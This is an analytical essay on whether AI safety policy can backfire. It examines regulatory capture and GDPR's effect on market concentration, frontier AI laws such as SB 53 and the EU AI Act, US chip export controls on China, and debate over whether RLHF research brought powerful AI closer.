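Fewer competitors can mean less pressure to cut corners. In most cases in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, disaster was less likely with two teams than with five. A rule that drove out careless developers could therefore reduce the danger twice, by removing them and by easing the race among those that remain. (The formal model in which enforcing safety lowered welfare was about a different harm, the developers' lost earnings.)

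But the surviving companies would hold more power, which is what defenders of open weights fear from closed models. They might also be no more careful than the companies they replaced. A small, safety-minded newcomer would have more trouble paying for compliance than a large, reckless company, and in the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a cautious entrant can improve the outcome.

A weak law can backfire in a different way, by persuading people that somebody is dealing with the danger or by replacing something better. Otherwise, it is usually no worse than no law. Suppose that several states' laws together lower the risk of catastrophe by 2 percentage points, and that a federal law would lower it by 1. The federal law helps if it adds to the state laws, but if it overrides them, the risk rises by 1 point. A captured regulator could do similar damage, because legislators who have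 set up an agency to handle a problem tend to stop working on it themselves.

### What happened to web companies under Europe's privacy law?

The best evidence on whether digital regulation entrenches large companies comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. Legislators passed it in April 2016, and enforcement began on 25 May 2018. It restricts what firms may do with personal data, and firms that violate it can be fined up to 4% of their worldwide revenue.

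In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) studied the companies that supply websites with services such as advertising, video hosting and visitor statistics. A browser contacts these suppliers when it opens a web page, so researchers can observe which ones each site uses. Throughout 2018, the three researchers repeatedly visited more than 27,000 popular websites through a connection that appeared to come from France.

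One week after enforcement began, the sites were using 15% fewer suppliers. They were more likely to keep the big ones, so market concentration rose by 17%, mostly because Google and Facebook gained share. Three-quarters of the drop in suppliers came within two days of the deadline, so it is hard to attribute to anything but the law.

Suppliers' own compliance costs don't fully explain this. A website takes a legal risk when it shares its visitors' data with a supplier, and Johnson and colleagues suggest that it may see a large supplier as safer or simply better. Something similar could happen in AI even if a law exempted small developers. A hospital or bank that feared liability might buy its model from a famous company because nobody would blame it for that choice.

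By the end of 2018, both supplier numbers and overall concentration had returned to their earlier levels. In advertising, the category that regulators watched most closely, sites still used 6% fewer suppliers and the market was still 6.3% more concentrated. The recovery doesn't prove that the law's effect was temporary, because websites had been adding suppliers for more than a decade and regulators fined nobody in this industry until late 2020. In a 2023 review, *Economic research on privacy regulation*, Johnson reports that sites again dropped suppliers and concentration rose around each of two later events, a tightening of the industry's own consent system in autumn 2020 and a French enforcement deadline in April 2021.

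The researchers didn't observe prices, so they can't say whether Google and Facebook used their larger share to charge more. But concentration increased most among suppliers that handle personal data. A law meant to protect people from data collection therefore gave two companies a larger share of it, at least for a while. Of the findings in the privacy research, this is the closest to the backfire that critics of AI regulation predict.

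### The missing apps

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps on Google's app store from July 2016 to October 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps per quarter then fell by 47%.

The apps that disappeared accounted for only about 3% of all usage, so few people would have missed them. The apps that developers never launched may have been a greater loss. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40%, which suggests that developers couldn't reliably tell in advance which apps would succeed, and that higher costs deterred successes as well as failures. Janßen and colleagues estimate that in the long run the fall in new apps would reduce the benefit consumers get from the app market by about a third.

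A rebuttal published by the University of Oxford (2022) attributes most of the disappearances to Google. In December 2017 Google announced that apps would have to meet newer technical standards, and it then removed outdated ones on a large scale for the first time. More than 116,000 apps disappeared in a single day, more than a month before enforcement of the privacy law began. Apple had always removed old apps, and its store had no similar collapse.

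The study lacks a comparison group that could show whether the law caused the apps to disappear. In the year after it took effect, 42% of apps from EU developers disappeared, but so did 38% to 50% of apps from developers in six distant countries, including India, Japan and Israel. The law might have had the same effect everywhere, since it applies to any developer with European users, but a clean-up by Google would have produced much the same pattern.

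The fall in new apps is harder to explain away, because new apps also fell by about half on Apple's store. In a survey of 650 app developers in Germany, one in seven said they had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. Still, none of this shows that the largest app companies gained. The study counted apps and their users, and a large company may own many small apps.

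### How far does the comparison go?

Many other studies in Johnson's review also found that the privacy law hurt smaller firms more. *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (2022) estimates that the law cut profits by 8% on average, and by almost twice as much for small technology companies. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) compares European firms with similar American ones, using seven years of records from a large cloud-computing provider. It estimates that the law raised the cost of data by 22%, with smaller increases for larger firms.

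Total production costs rose much less, with increases ranging from 0.08% in manufacturing to 0.62% in software, because data is a small part of what firms pay for. Profits could still fall a lot. If a software company keeps $8 of every $100 in sales, its costs are $92, and a 0.62% rise in those costs cuts its profit by about 7%. Demirer and colleagues also left out fixed costs, which don't vary with how much a firm produces and which burden small firms most.

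Evidence from the privacy law therefore supports the claim that complex regulation can hurt small companies more than large ones. The size of the effect is less certain. CNIL (2025), the French data regulator, thinks researchers can probably identify the direction and rough scale of such effects but not measure them precisely.

Two differences make it risky to apply these results to frontier AI. First, the privacy law affects more than 20 million firms, including very small ones, while frontier AI laws mostly target a handful of developers. Becoming one of those developers takes hundreds of millions of dollars, even before compliance costs. Second, the privacy law restricted the use of personal data, which online advertising relies on. Requiring a developer to publish a safety plan doesn't restrict anything it needs to build a model, though a strict licence might.

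The privacy law also had benefits. Two years after it took effect, European firms stored 26% less data than comparable American ones. If an AI law reduced dangerous behaviour by a similar amount, a somewhat more concentrated industry might be worth accepting.

### How do AI companies influence policy?

To study regulatory capture in AI, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. They asked how companies influence American policy and what a captured policy would look like. The experts included current and former congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks. The researchers did not contact anyone who then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI.

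| Channel | Interviews that named it as important | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Companies steer debate, for instance by warning that regulation would let China win |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbyists hold private meetings, dinners and briefings |
| Academic capture | 10 | Companies fund research centres and lend academics the compute they need |
| Managing information | 9 | Companies withhold facts such as the contents of their training data |
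| Status | 7 | Officials defer to famous executives and to people who build AI |
| Media capture | 7 | Companies influence journalists, who in turn influence officials |

The experts mostly feared that the companies would get weak rules or none. Only three of the 17 interviews touched on companies using policy against competitors, and two of those experts doubted that it was happening. One said that AI companies had no reason to build barriers because they hadn't yet turned their products into successful businesses, but that argument no longer holds after Anthropic's rapid growth. The other said that regulatory barriers hardly matter when a training run costs billions, which is even truer today.

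The seventeen interviews can show how influence works but not how much difference it makes. Most of the experts interviewed didn't think that the industry had already captured American AI policy. AIAL's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* searched 100 articles published around the EU AI Act negotiations and three international AI summits, and found 249 cases that fitted known patterns of corporate capture. The count doesn't show how many of these attempts succeeded, and the sample covers only the weeks when lobbying would have been heaviest.

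Lobbyists for weaker rules often argue that regulation burdens small companies. An Amazon-sponsored study, covered in MLex's *GDPR needs 'risk-based' changes to combat heavy economic burden, study finds* (2025), concluded that the costs of the privacy law had reduced small firms' profits. Independent researchers have found the same, so the conclusion is probably right. But looser privacy rules would also help Amazon, so legislators who hear about the burden on start-ups should check who would gain most from lifting it.

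### Whom do the AI laws cover?

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires the largest frontier developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, has similar aims. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce their risks. All three laws use a model's training compute, counted in mathematical operations, to determine whether it is powerful enough for these requirements to apply.

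| Law | Threshold for the main safety duties |
|---|---|
| SB 53 | A model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and annual revenue above $500 million |
| RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it | A model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, at a compute cost above $100 million |
| RAISE Act, as the governor agreed to sign it | Close to SB 53, with the same revenue threshold |
| EU AI Act | A model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, whatever the developer's revenue |

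SB 53 puts lighter duties, such as publishing basic information about new models, on developers that exceed its compute threshold but not its revenue threshold. A typical AI start-up builds products on other companies' models and exceeds neither. The fixed-cost argument is therefore a weak objection to the main duties in the two American laws.

The argument applies more strongly to the European law. Its compute threshold is ten times lower and it has no revenue test, so a start-up that trained a large enough model would have the same main duties as Google. Developers of less powerful general-purpose models also have some duties, including documentation. Economists measured what the privacy law cost firms of different sizes, but they haven't had time to do the same for any of the AI laws. SB 53 has applied only since January 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect in 2027.

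A compute threshold also covers smaller companies over time. If the price of computing power keeps falling by 30% a year, a training run that costs $100 million today will cost about $17 million in five years. For this reason, the drafters of SB 1047, a stricter Californian bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, added a minimum training cost of $100 million.

### Regulating companies instead of models

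In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose dropping compute thresholds and regulating large developers as companies. The rules would apply to any company that spends more than a certain amount each year on AI research or compute. American law already regulates banks and insurers as companies because their risky products change too quickly for legislators to list.

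Their main complaint is that training compute is a poor guide to danger. Soon after the veto of SB 1047, OpenAI released o1, which gave better answers when it spent more computing time on a question. The smaller o1-mini beat many frontier models at writing software, but training it almost certainly took fewer than 10²⁶ operations, so a law with that threshold would not have covered it.

Training compute is also hard to define. Regulators would have to decide whether to count the computing used when one model writes training data for another, when a training run fails and starts again, and when a model keeps learning after release. Companies would have an incentive to choose whichever counting method kept them below the threshold. Regulators would then have to audit training in detail, at great expense to both sides and with little gain in safety.

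Regulating the company also covers dangers that don't come from any single model, such as an employee who sabotages safety systems or the theft of secret research methods. And it spares small firms, since the United States has only five to ten frontier developers by Ball and Ramakrishnan's count.

A laboratory with $2 billion from investors and nothing to sell would escape the main duties of SB 53, which depend on revenue, but a spending threshold would cover it. Neither test would cover a small group that copied or altered a dangerous open model. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that rules about models and their uses should still have some role.

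The proposal reduces the danger from fixed costs more than the danger of capture. A regulator whose whole job is to supervise fewer than ten companies will deal with the same executives and lawyers year after year. One expert whom Wei and colleagues interviewed compared AI with nuclear energy in the 1950s, when few people had the necessary expertise without having ties to the industry. The expert expected officials to move back and forth between government and the companies.

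### What have the companies fought for?

In 2025 and 2026, the largest companies tried to avoid, weaken or replace strict safety rules more often than they asked for them. We would expect the opposite if they saw such rules as protection from competitors.

The main exception is Anthropic, which endorsed SB 53. The law's main duties don't apply to small companies, so it couldn't have protected Anthropic from small rivals, but it could have put pressure on large ones. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that big companies may want to turn their existing practices into law, which costs them little and forces competitors to match them. Anthropic had already published a safety policy of the kind SB 53 requires. But a company that sincerely wants higher standards would also want competitors to match its practices, and the law's benefits don't depend on Anthropic's motive.

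In 2025, OpenAI and Google both urged the White House to support a federal approach that would override state AI laws. Congress then considered a ten-year ban on enforcing such laws, which Amodei publicly opposed and the Senate rejected 99 to 1. In August, OpenAI wrote to California's governor, asking the state to treat companies that had signed up to European or federal arrangements as complying with its own rules.

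In New York, the governor's changes to the RAISE Act cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had backed a political fund that campaigned against the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores. In Europe, Meta refused to sign the code of practice that explains how to comply with the AI Act, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it.

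Small companies lobby for weak rules too. The French start-up Mistral sought an exemption from the EU AI Act with the help of Cédric O, a co-founder and former senior French official. An exemption for small developers, which can guard against regulatory capture, can therefore also result from it.

This record is evidence of what the companies want, so it tests the claim about capture better than the claim about fixed costs. A company can oppose a law because it is expensive and still gain from it if the law hurts its rivals more. Google and Facebook increased their share of the web market after the privacy law, whether or not they supported it. But for AI so far, the evidence that companies weaken safety rules is much stronger than the evidence that they use those rules to shut out competitors.

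### Anthropic's draft and the bills in Congress

Anthropic's draft federal bill tests whether the exception holds. Politico published the text on 16 October. According to The Next Web's report that month, "Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash", the government could have blocked a model only by convincing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Outside organisations would not have needed a licence to evaluate models. Safety advocates thought the draft was weaker than the leading bill already in Congress.

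None of this would have done much to keep out small competitors. The more serious problem was that the proposed law would have overridden state laws, possibly including stronger ones, which is how a weak law can backfire. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was imprecise and promised to rewrite it, so the effect would depend on the new text.

By early December, members of Congress had made three larger proposals, none of which has become law. Transformer's article "The strongest AI bills yet" (December 2026) reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. All three would also leave stronger state laws in place, which avoids the clearest way a federal law could backfire.

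Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act carry different risks of entrenching large companies. The FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so it is more likely to achieve too little than to drive out small firms. The MONITOR Act would require developers of advanced models to get approval before release. This is closer to the licensing that Stigler's followers worry about, because a company with ten products on sale can wait for a decision more easily than one whose only product is under review. How much this advantage matters depends on which models count as advanced. If only the largest developers needed approval, the rule might help smaller competitors catch up.

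The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended harm that their models do to outsiders. These evaluators would depend less on what companies chose to tell them, which is one of the main channels of influence described in the interviews. But they would also work alongside the people they were checking. Wei and colleagues cite research finding that bank supervisors came to identify with the financial industry through this kind of contact. An evaluator who hopes for a job at a frontier lab would have another reason to be lenient.

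## Do chip export controls speed up the rival they are meant to slow?

American law can require American AI companies to host evaluators, but it can't require this of Chinese companies. The United States tries to hold Chinese developers back mostly by restricting their access to compute. In 2022 it banned exports of the best AI chips to China, and it has since restricted memory, chipmaking machines and rented computing power.

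Chip controls could make AI safer in two ways. If Chinese companies have fewer chips, American companies have a longer lead and can slow down for safety work without falling behind. America could also offer to relax the controls in return for an agreement to limit dangerous AI. In the favoured scenario, decisive AI (AI powerful enough to settle the race or cause a catastrophe) arrives before China can replace the missing chips.

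Critics expect the controls to backfire if decisive AI arrives after the delay to China has ended. By then, China might have built its own supply chain, learned to do more with fewer chips, and stopped trusting American proposals. America would have given up its influence over China's chips without slowing China when it mattered.

Even if the controls preserve America's lead, they make AI safer only if somebody uses that lead for safety. McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, *China's AI Chip Deficit*, describes their goal as maximising America's AI advantage over China. A government could pursue that goal by racing further ahead.

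### What the controls cover

An AI chip combines logic, which does the calculations, with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supplies the data. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the world's AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes them. In China, Huawei designs the leading AI chips, SMIC makes logic for them and CXMT makes memory.

Chip factories print circuits with lithography machines. The most advanced type uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells it. American pressure led the Netherlands to block the sale of an EUV machine to China in 2019, and none has reached China since, according to *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026). But China imported about 180 older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines between 2021 and 2024. The immersion type of DUV machine can make 7-nanometre chips through repeated exposures.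 TSMC began producing chips of that generation in 2018 and now makes 2-nanometre chips, which have much denser circuits.

The controls on AI chips have grown since 2022, but *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster, says they expanded "in fits and starts".

| Date | Measure | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Ban on exporting chips as capable as Nvidia's A100, or better | Stop direct purchases |
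| October 2023 | Wider definition of banned chips | Stop sales of chips that Nvidia had weakened to stay within the limits |
| December 2024 | Controls on HBM | Deprive Chinese chip designers of foreign memory |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system | Control where chips go, including through third countries |
| May 2025 | Government announces that it won't enforce the Diffusion Rule | Loosening, after protests from industry and allies |
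| December 2025 | Approval of sales of Nvidia's H200 to China | Loosening, partly from fear that Huawei was becoming a serious competitor |
| November 2026 | Licences for data centres that give Chinese companies remote access, and for chip exports to five more countries | Stop overseas rental and diversion |

Before November 2026, Chinese companies could rent chips abroad that they weren't allowed to import. Suppliers now need a licence if they know that a data centre, or a group of linked ones, will give such companies more computing power than about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide. Data centres that already exceed this limit have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which issued the rule, says it should stop companies from using remote access to get around the existing restrictions (BIS, 2026).

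Export controls can alarm China long before they cause a shortage. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese firms stockpiled about 13 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in the last months of 2024, before the memory controls took effect. That was enough for roughly one to two million of Huawei's chips, and Epoch AI expects it to last into 2026. The controls therefore gave China a strong reason to make its own HBM more than a year before the stockpile is expected to run out.

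### Is Huawei catching up?

Huawei's orders are some of the best evidence that the controls have backfired. Nvidia had about 90% of China's AI chip market before the controls, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Its share has since collapsed. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reports that Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026, with orders from Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent.

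Production is growing quickly too. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. McGuire's median forecast, from December 2025, was only 1 million. But these chips are weak, and the best of them is about half as powerful as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Together they have the computing power of 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of the 23 million that Nvidia's 5.9 million chips are equivalent to.

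Memory is currently the main constraint on Huawei's chip production. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* calculates that SMIC could make tens of millions of logic dies a year for Huawei if it used all its advanced capacity. But Epoch AI estimates that only 240,000 of Huawei's chips in 2026 will use Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Another 750,000 will use a slower kind of memory, and the rest depend on stockpiled or smuggled HBM. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output would be about 0.5% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 1% in 2028.

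China is making progress on memory. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to go from starting 5,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 a month in 2028. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM would then fall from 73-fold to 11-fold. But over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in compute per gigabyte of memory would grow from 2.7-fold to 9-fold, partly because Huawei's manufacturers can't get the best lithography machines. Nvidia's advantage in total compute would therefore shrink only from about 200-fold to 100-fold.

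The controls also encourage Huawei to look for methods they don't cover. It plans to start stacking layers of logic in its AI chips in 2030, using bonding tools that China can mostly still import. Nvidia expects to start stacking denser layers two years earlier.

Software could help Huawei sooner, because Chinese labs that move their work to its chips expose flaws that its engineers can fix. Epoch AI thinks this could become a self-reinforcing cycle but is still at an early stage. When the Chinese lab DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's chips, it couldn't complete a run even with Huawei's engineers there to help, and went back to Nvidia.

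The controls have probably strengthened Huawei as a business, but they haven't given China more compute. TrendForce's *2026 China AI Chip Industry* finds that the gap between China's demand for compute and its supply is still widening.

### Doing more with less

A shortage of chips might make researchers more inventive. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, says Chinese researchers have been "incredibly inventive" despite having far less compute. DeepSeek is the usual example because it built models that competed with American ones at a much lower reported cost.

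But DeepSeek doesn't seem to think efficiency has solved its shortage of compute. McGuire notes that the company has repeatedly called access to compute its biggest constraint, including in a December 2025 technical paper. More efficient methods also help labs with more chips, and American labs can copy the ones that Chinese labs publish.

Suppose the compute needed for a given level of performance normally halves every eight months, and scarcity makes Chinese labs improve their methods 20% faster. After three years, they would need about 54% as much compute as other labs to reach the same performance, so the controls would have backfired if they had cut Chinese labs' compute by less than 46%. After ten years, Chinese labs would need only an eighth as much compute as other labs, so the controls would have backfired unless they had cut Chinese labs' compute by at least seven-eighths.

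The 20% figure is invented, and nobody has measured the real effect. It could even be negative, because researchers need compute to test new methods. The ten-year result assumes that Chinese labs could keep their methods secret for a decade. Still, the calculation shows why this form of backfire is a bigger concern with long timelines.

Some of the apparent efficiency came from distilling American models. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have made this harder, which has slowed Chinese labs. The Chinese company Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November 2026. It missed its schedule, partly because of the safeguards against distillation, and instead released GLM-5.4, which adapts an older model about a quarter of that size. According to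 the company, design changes let GLM-5.4 perform as well as models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters. Critics of the controls predict this kind of adaptation.

### Smuggled parts and rented chips

Huawei's past output is a poor guide to what China can produce by itself, because much of it relied on parts that the controls were meant to block. McGuire reports that TSMC illicitly made nearly 3 million logic dies for Huawei's AI chips in 2023 and 2024. According to Epoch AI, Huawei bought them through a shell company.

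Smuggling probably can't close the gap between Huawei's output and Nvidia's. Epoch AI considers a scenario in which Huawei smuggles ten times as much high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2028 as it gets from Chinese factories. The smuggled memory would cost more than $40 billion, and Huawei's output would still be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

Renting chips abroad has been more useful to Chinese labs, so the November rule could affect them quickly. People familiar with Moonshot's plans told reporters that the company usually leaves six months between major releases and expects that interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute. If each release brought the same improvement as before, Moonshot would progress at half its former speed and fall another six months behind for every year this lasted. One of the sources said Z.AI's delayed model could slip to the first quarter of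 2027 or later.

These forecasts come from anonymous sources, and a company that wants more government help has a reason to exaggerate a shortage. But the forecasts fit DeepSeek's public statements and its return to Nvidia's chips. The Business Times also reports that Asian data centres are approaching American clients to replace Chinese demand, so at least some of them expect to lose Chinese business. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) says the gap between Chinese models and their competitors could be up to nine months, which would be longer than most recent estimates.

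The rule is only a few weeks old, and the government could grant licences generously or fail to catch companies that hide their customers. If it works as the labs fear, it will slow them much sooner than limits on chipmaking machines could.

### Would China have built its own chips anyway?

China was trying to become self-sufficient in chips long before the export controls of 2022. In 2014 its government set up a national fund to invest in the industry, and in 2015 it made chips a priority in its "Made in China 2025" plan. Huawei first released its software for AI chips in 2018. Critics can therefore blame the controls only for however much they sped up China's chip programme.

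Export controls may have sped up Chinese chipmaking a good deal. Subsidies can pay for factories, but Chinese technology companies still preferred Nvidia's chips. The controls gave Huawei customers it might otherwise have taken years to win over. Beijing also contributed by blocking imports of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip that America was willing to sell. McGuire thinks the block was almost certainly a negotiating tactic to get better chips.

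A rough calculation suggests that China has still lost far more compute than it has gained. Before the controls, Nvidia earned 20% to 25% of its revenue in China. If Chinese companies had bought 20% of Nvidia's output in 2026, they would have received the equivalent of 4.6 million H100s, about five times as much as Huawei will make. Even a 10% share would have given them the equivalent of 2.3 million.

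The same seems likely to hold at the end of the decade. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will produce the equivalent of nearly 100 million H100s in 2028, so a 20% share would be close to 20 million. In Epoch's optimistic case for China, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million in 2030. The calculation overstates the loss to the extent that Chinese companies rent or smuggle chips, and other buyers might have outbid them for some of Nvidia's supply. But it also errs in the other direction, because it counts every chip that Huawei makes as a result of the controls, including those it would have made anyway.

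Different controls carry different risks of backfire. If America banned only the sale of finished chips, it would give Huawei a large market and leave it free to expand. Limits on memory and chipmaking machines slow that expansion. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese factories can barely keep up with demand for Huawei's chips. While that lasts, letting Nvidia sell in China again would mostly add to the country's compute without taking many sales from Huawei. McGuire calculates that 3 million H200s would give China more computing power in 2026 than it could produce itself in any year before 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Once Chinese factories can meet demand, American sales might do more to hold Huawei back.

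### Which arrives first?

The case for the controls is strongest if decisive AI arrives before China can mass-produce good chips. That depends largely on lithography.

| Milestone | Earlier estimate | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese immersion DUV machines | Fully domestic machines by 2030 (Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis) | Large-scale commercial use in the mid-2030s (Low and colleagues) |
| Chinese EUV machines | Pre-commercial machines by 2030 (Patel) | Large-scale commercial use in the late 2030s (Low and colleagues) |

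These forecasts may conflict less than they appear to. ASML's EUV machines were arguably pre-commercial for 13 years, from 2006 to 2019, before chipmakers used them in commercial production.

Low and colleagues published their forecast in June 2026. A month later, Chen's *China reportedly starts making homegrown DUV chipmaking tools* (2026) reported that China had begun making immersion DUV machines. ASML's shares fell more than 7% in a day. ChinaTechNews.com's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) contrasted the news with the forecast. The first five machines have gone to chip factories for testing, according to DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026).

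The forecast was about large-scale production of 7-nanometre chips, so news of the first deliveries doesn't refute it. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) compares China's five machines a year with ASML's 130. But the speed of the first deliveries is a reason to take the earlier dates more seriously.

China is much further from EUV. In October 2026, a Chinese start-up unveiled a 15-watt light source that is three to five years from mass production (Li, 2026, *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*). The light source is only one part of the machine. An analyst quoted in Tom's Hardware's *China's EUV technology 'at a similar stage to ASML in 2004'* puts China about where ASML was 15 years before commercial production. China could go faster than ASML did because it knows the technology works and can follow ASML's example.

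Many people who worry about AI expect the decisive period to come sooner than this. Amodei warned of agents taking over the internet by 2027, and the AI Futures Project, in its version of Plan A, expects an intelligence explosion to be close in about 2030. Even Decker rules out a path to human extinction only for the next three years or so. On any of these timelines, China would still be short of good chips. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it is also plausible that progress will slow before 2030. If decisive AI then took until the 2040s, China would probably have its own machines.

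Readers can combine these dates with the threshold formula. If there is an 80% chance that decisive AI arrives before China can replace the chips, the controls do net harm only if the harm they would do if it arrived later is more than four times the benefit they would bring if it arrived before then. If the chance is 40%, they do net harm if that harm is more than two-thirds of the benefit.

Very short timelines also weaken the case for controls on chipmaking machines. Blocking the export of a lithography machine today has little effect on the chips that Chinese labs will use in 2027, so if decisive AI is only a year away, rules on renting and buying chips matter far more. Controls on machines would have their largest effect in the early 2030s, and they may also give China the strongest reason to replace its foreign suppliers.

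### Do the controls make a deal harder?

The controls give America leverage because it can offer to lift them in exchange for an agreement. America would lose that leverage if China learned to make its own chips, so supporters who want to trade the controls for a deal should want to do so fairly soon. Salib's proposal to threaten China's trade likewise works only while China needs what America and its allies sell.

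An independent Chinese chip industry would also make an international AI agreement harder to verify. Many proposals rely on tracking AI chips, which is simpler when TSMC makes most of them. If China made more of its own chips, inspectors would need access to factories that the Chinese government might prefer to keep secret.

Controls could instead partly substitute for an agreement with China. *America First*, an essay on whether the United States could slow AI progress alone, points out that the United States needs China's cooperation only if China would otherwise overtake it. The longer the controls keep China behind, the less an American slowdown depends on that cooperation. But the controls don't stop Chinese labs from eventually building dangerous AI.

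Chinese commentators often see the controls as part of an effort to hold their country back. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) quotes several who think American executives calling for a slowdown and American officials opposing one share the aim of containing China. One of them, the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua, says American companies want everybody else to slow down while they keep running. A Foreign Ministry spokesperson responded to the slowdown debate by criticising "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition".

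Qi's article appeared in the Global Times, a state-run newspaper, so it is better evidence of China's public position than of what its officials privately believe. But it shows a real difficulty for people who want both controls and an agreement, because controls make it safer for America to slow down but also make its offer look like a trick. Amodei called for stricter chip controls and a slowdown in the same essay, which Qi presents as a sign that Amodei wants to protect America's lead.

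America could make its offer more believable by slowing its own companies first and letting China verify the slowdown, much as Lifland suggests. It could also promise to relax particular controls if China accepted inspections. This second option is hard to reconcile with McGuire's case for the controls, because he values them for preserving America's advantage.

So far, the controls haven't prevented all cooperation. The White House took steps towards a hotline with China for AI incidents in the same autumn that it restricted remote access to chips. The Center for American Progress, another think tank, had urged the two countries to use their September meeting to start making more time for safety work. The Carnegie Endowment argues that both would gain from sharing safety tests and safeguards, since China may well make some of the breakthroughs. But a hotline or a shared test requires very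 little of either side, whereas a limit on frontier AI would require China to believe that America wasn't using it to stay ahead. The controls probably make that harder to believe, though China would have had reasons for distrust without them.

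## Can safety research and testing bring the danger closer?

Sharing safety tests requires little of either country, partly because few people object to safety research. But critics argue that this work can also backfire because it makes AI more profitable, much of it is ordinary AI progress under another name, and preventing small failures makes the eventual large one worse. Some also fear that it could produce an AI so obedient that its owner could use it to seize power. None of these arguments depends on companies trading extra safety for speed, as they do in some of the race models.

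### Teaching a model what people like

After pre-training, a language model can continue a text but often fails to follow instructions. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fixes much of this. People compare several answers to the same request and pick the best. Researchers train a second model to predict these choices, then train the language model to give answers that the second model scores highly.

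Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, saw it as groundwork for more ambitious safety plans. In one of them, two AIs would debate so that a human could judge work too difficult to check directly. Like RLHF, that plan needs a way to train models on expensive human judgements. But critics say RLHF helped turn language models into products people wanted, which drew money into the AI race.

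In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had put him among the 100 people who sped up AI the most, but not among the top ten. He estimated the speedup at a few tenths of a percent over those years, which brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days. He called this a wild guess. He also argued that training models to imitate good examples worked nearly as well as RLHF, and that companies would have adopted RLHF anyway once it mattered commercially.

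Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disagreed in the comments. He thought ChatGPT had added about $10 billion to investment in AI, and that RLHF deserved at least half the credit. Christiano accepted that the $10 billion was plausible as a share of all AI spending, which Habryka put at $200 billion to $500 billion a year. But he thought AI would have arrived only 1 to 4 weeks later if OpenAI hadn't released ChatGPT, while Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks. If RLHF was responsible for half of Habryka's estimate, it made AI arrive 4 to 8 weeks sooner.

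They also disagreed about why ChatGPT succeeded. Christiano thought it was because the chat interface was free and simple, and because few people had noticed how good language models already were. He had seen only modest differences in comparisons of two OpenAI models from 2022, one trained with RLHF and one without. Habryka pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved so badly in early 2023 that he considered it commercially useless. He believed Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, but this was an outsider's guess, and another commenter blamed poor training data.

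Another critic argued that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, the safety researchers achieved nothing, and if not, they sped up AI. Christiano replied that doing something sooner still matters, and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefits. If RLHF came a year early, the investment it attracted and the safety research that built on it also came a year early.

Even by Habryka's figures, RLHF had a fairly small effect compared with scaling up language models. Christiano himself considers scaling the stronger charge against safety-minded researchers. Losing one or two months would outweigh the benefits of RLHF only if the technique had contributed very little to alignment.

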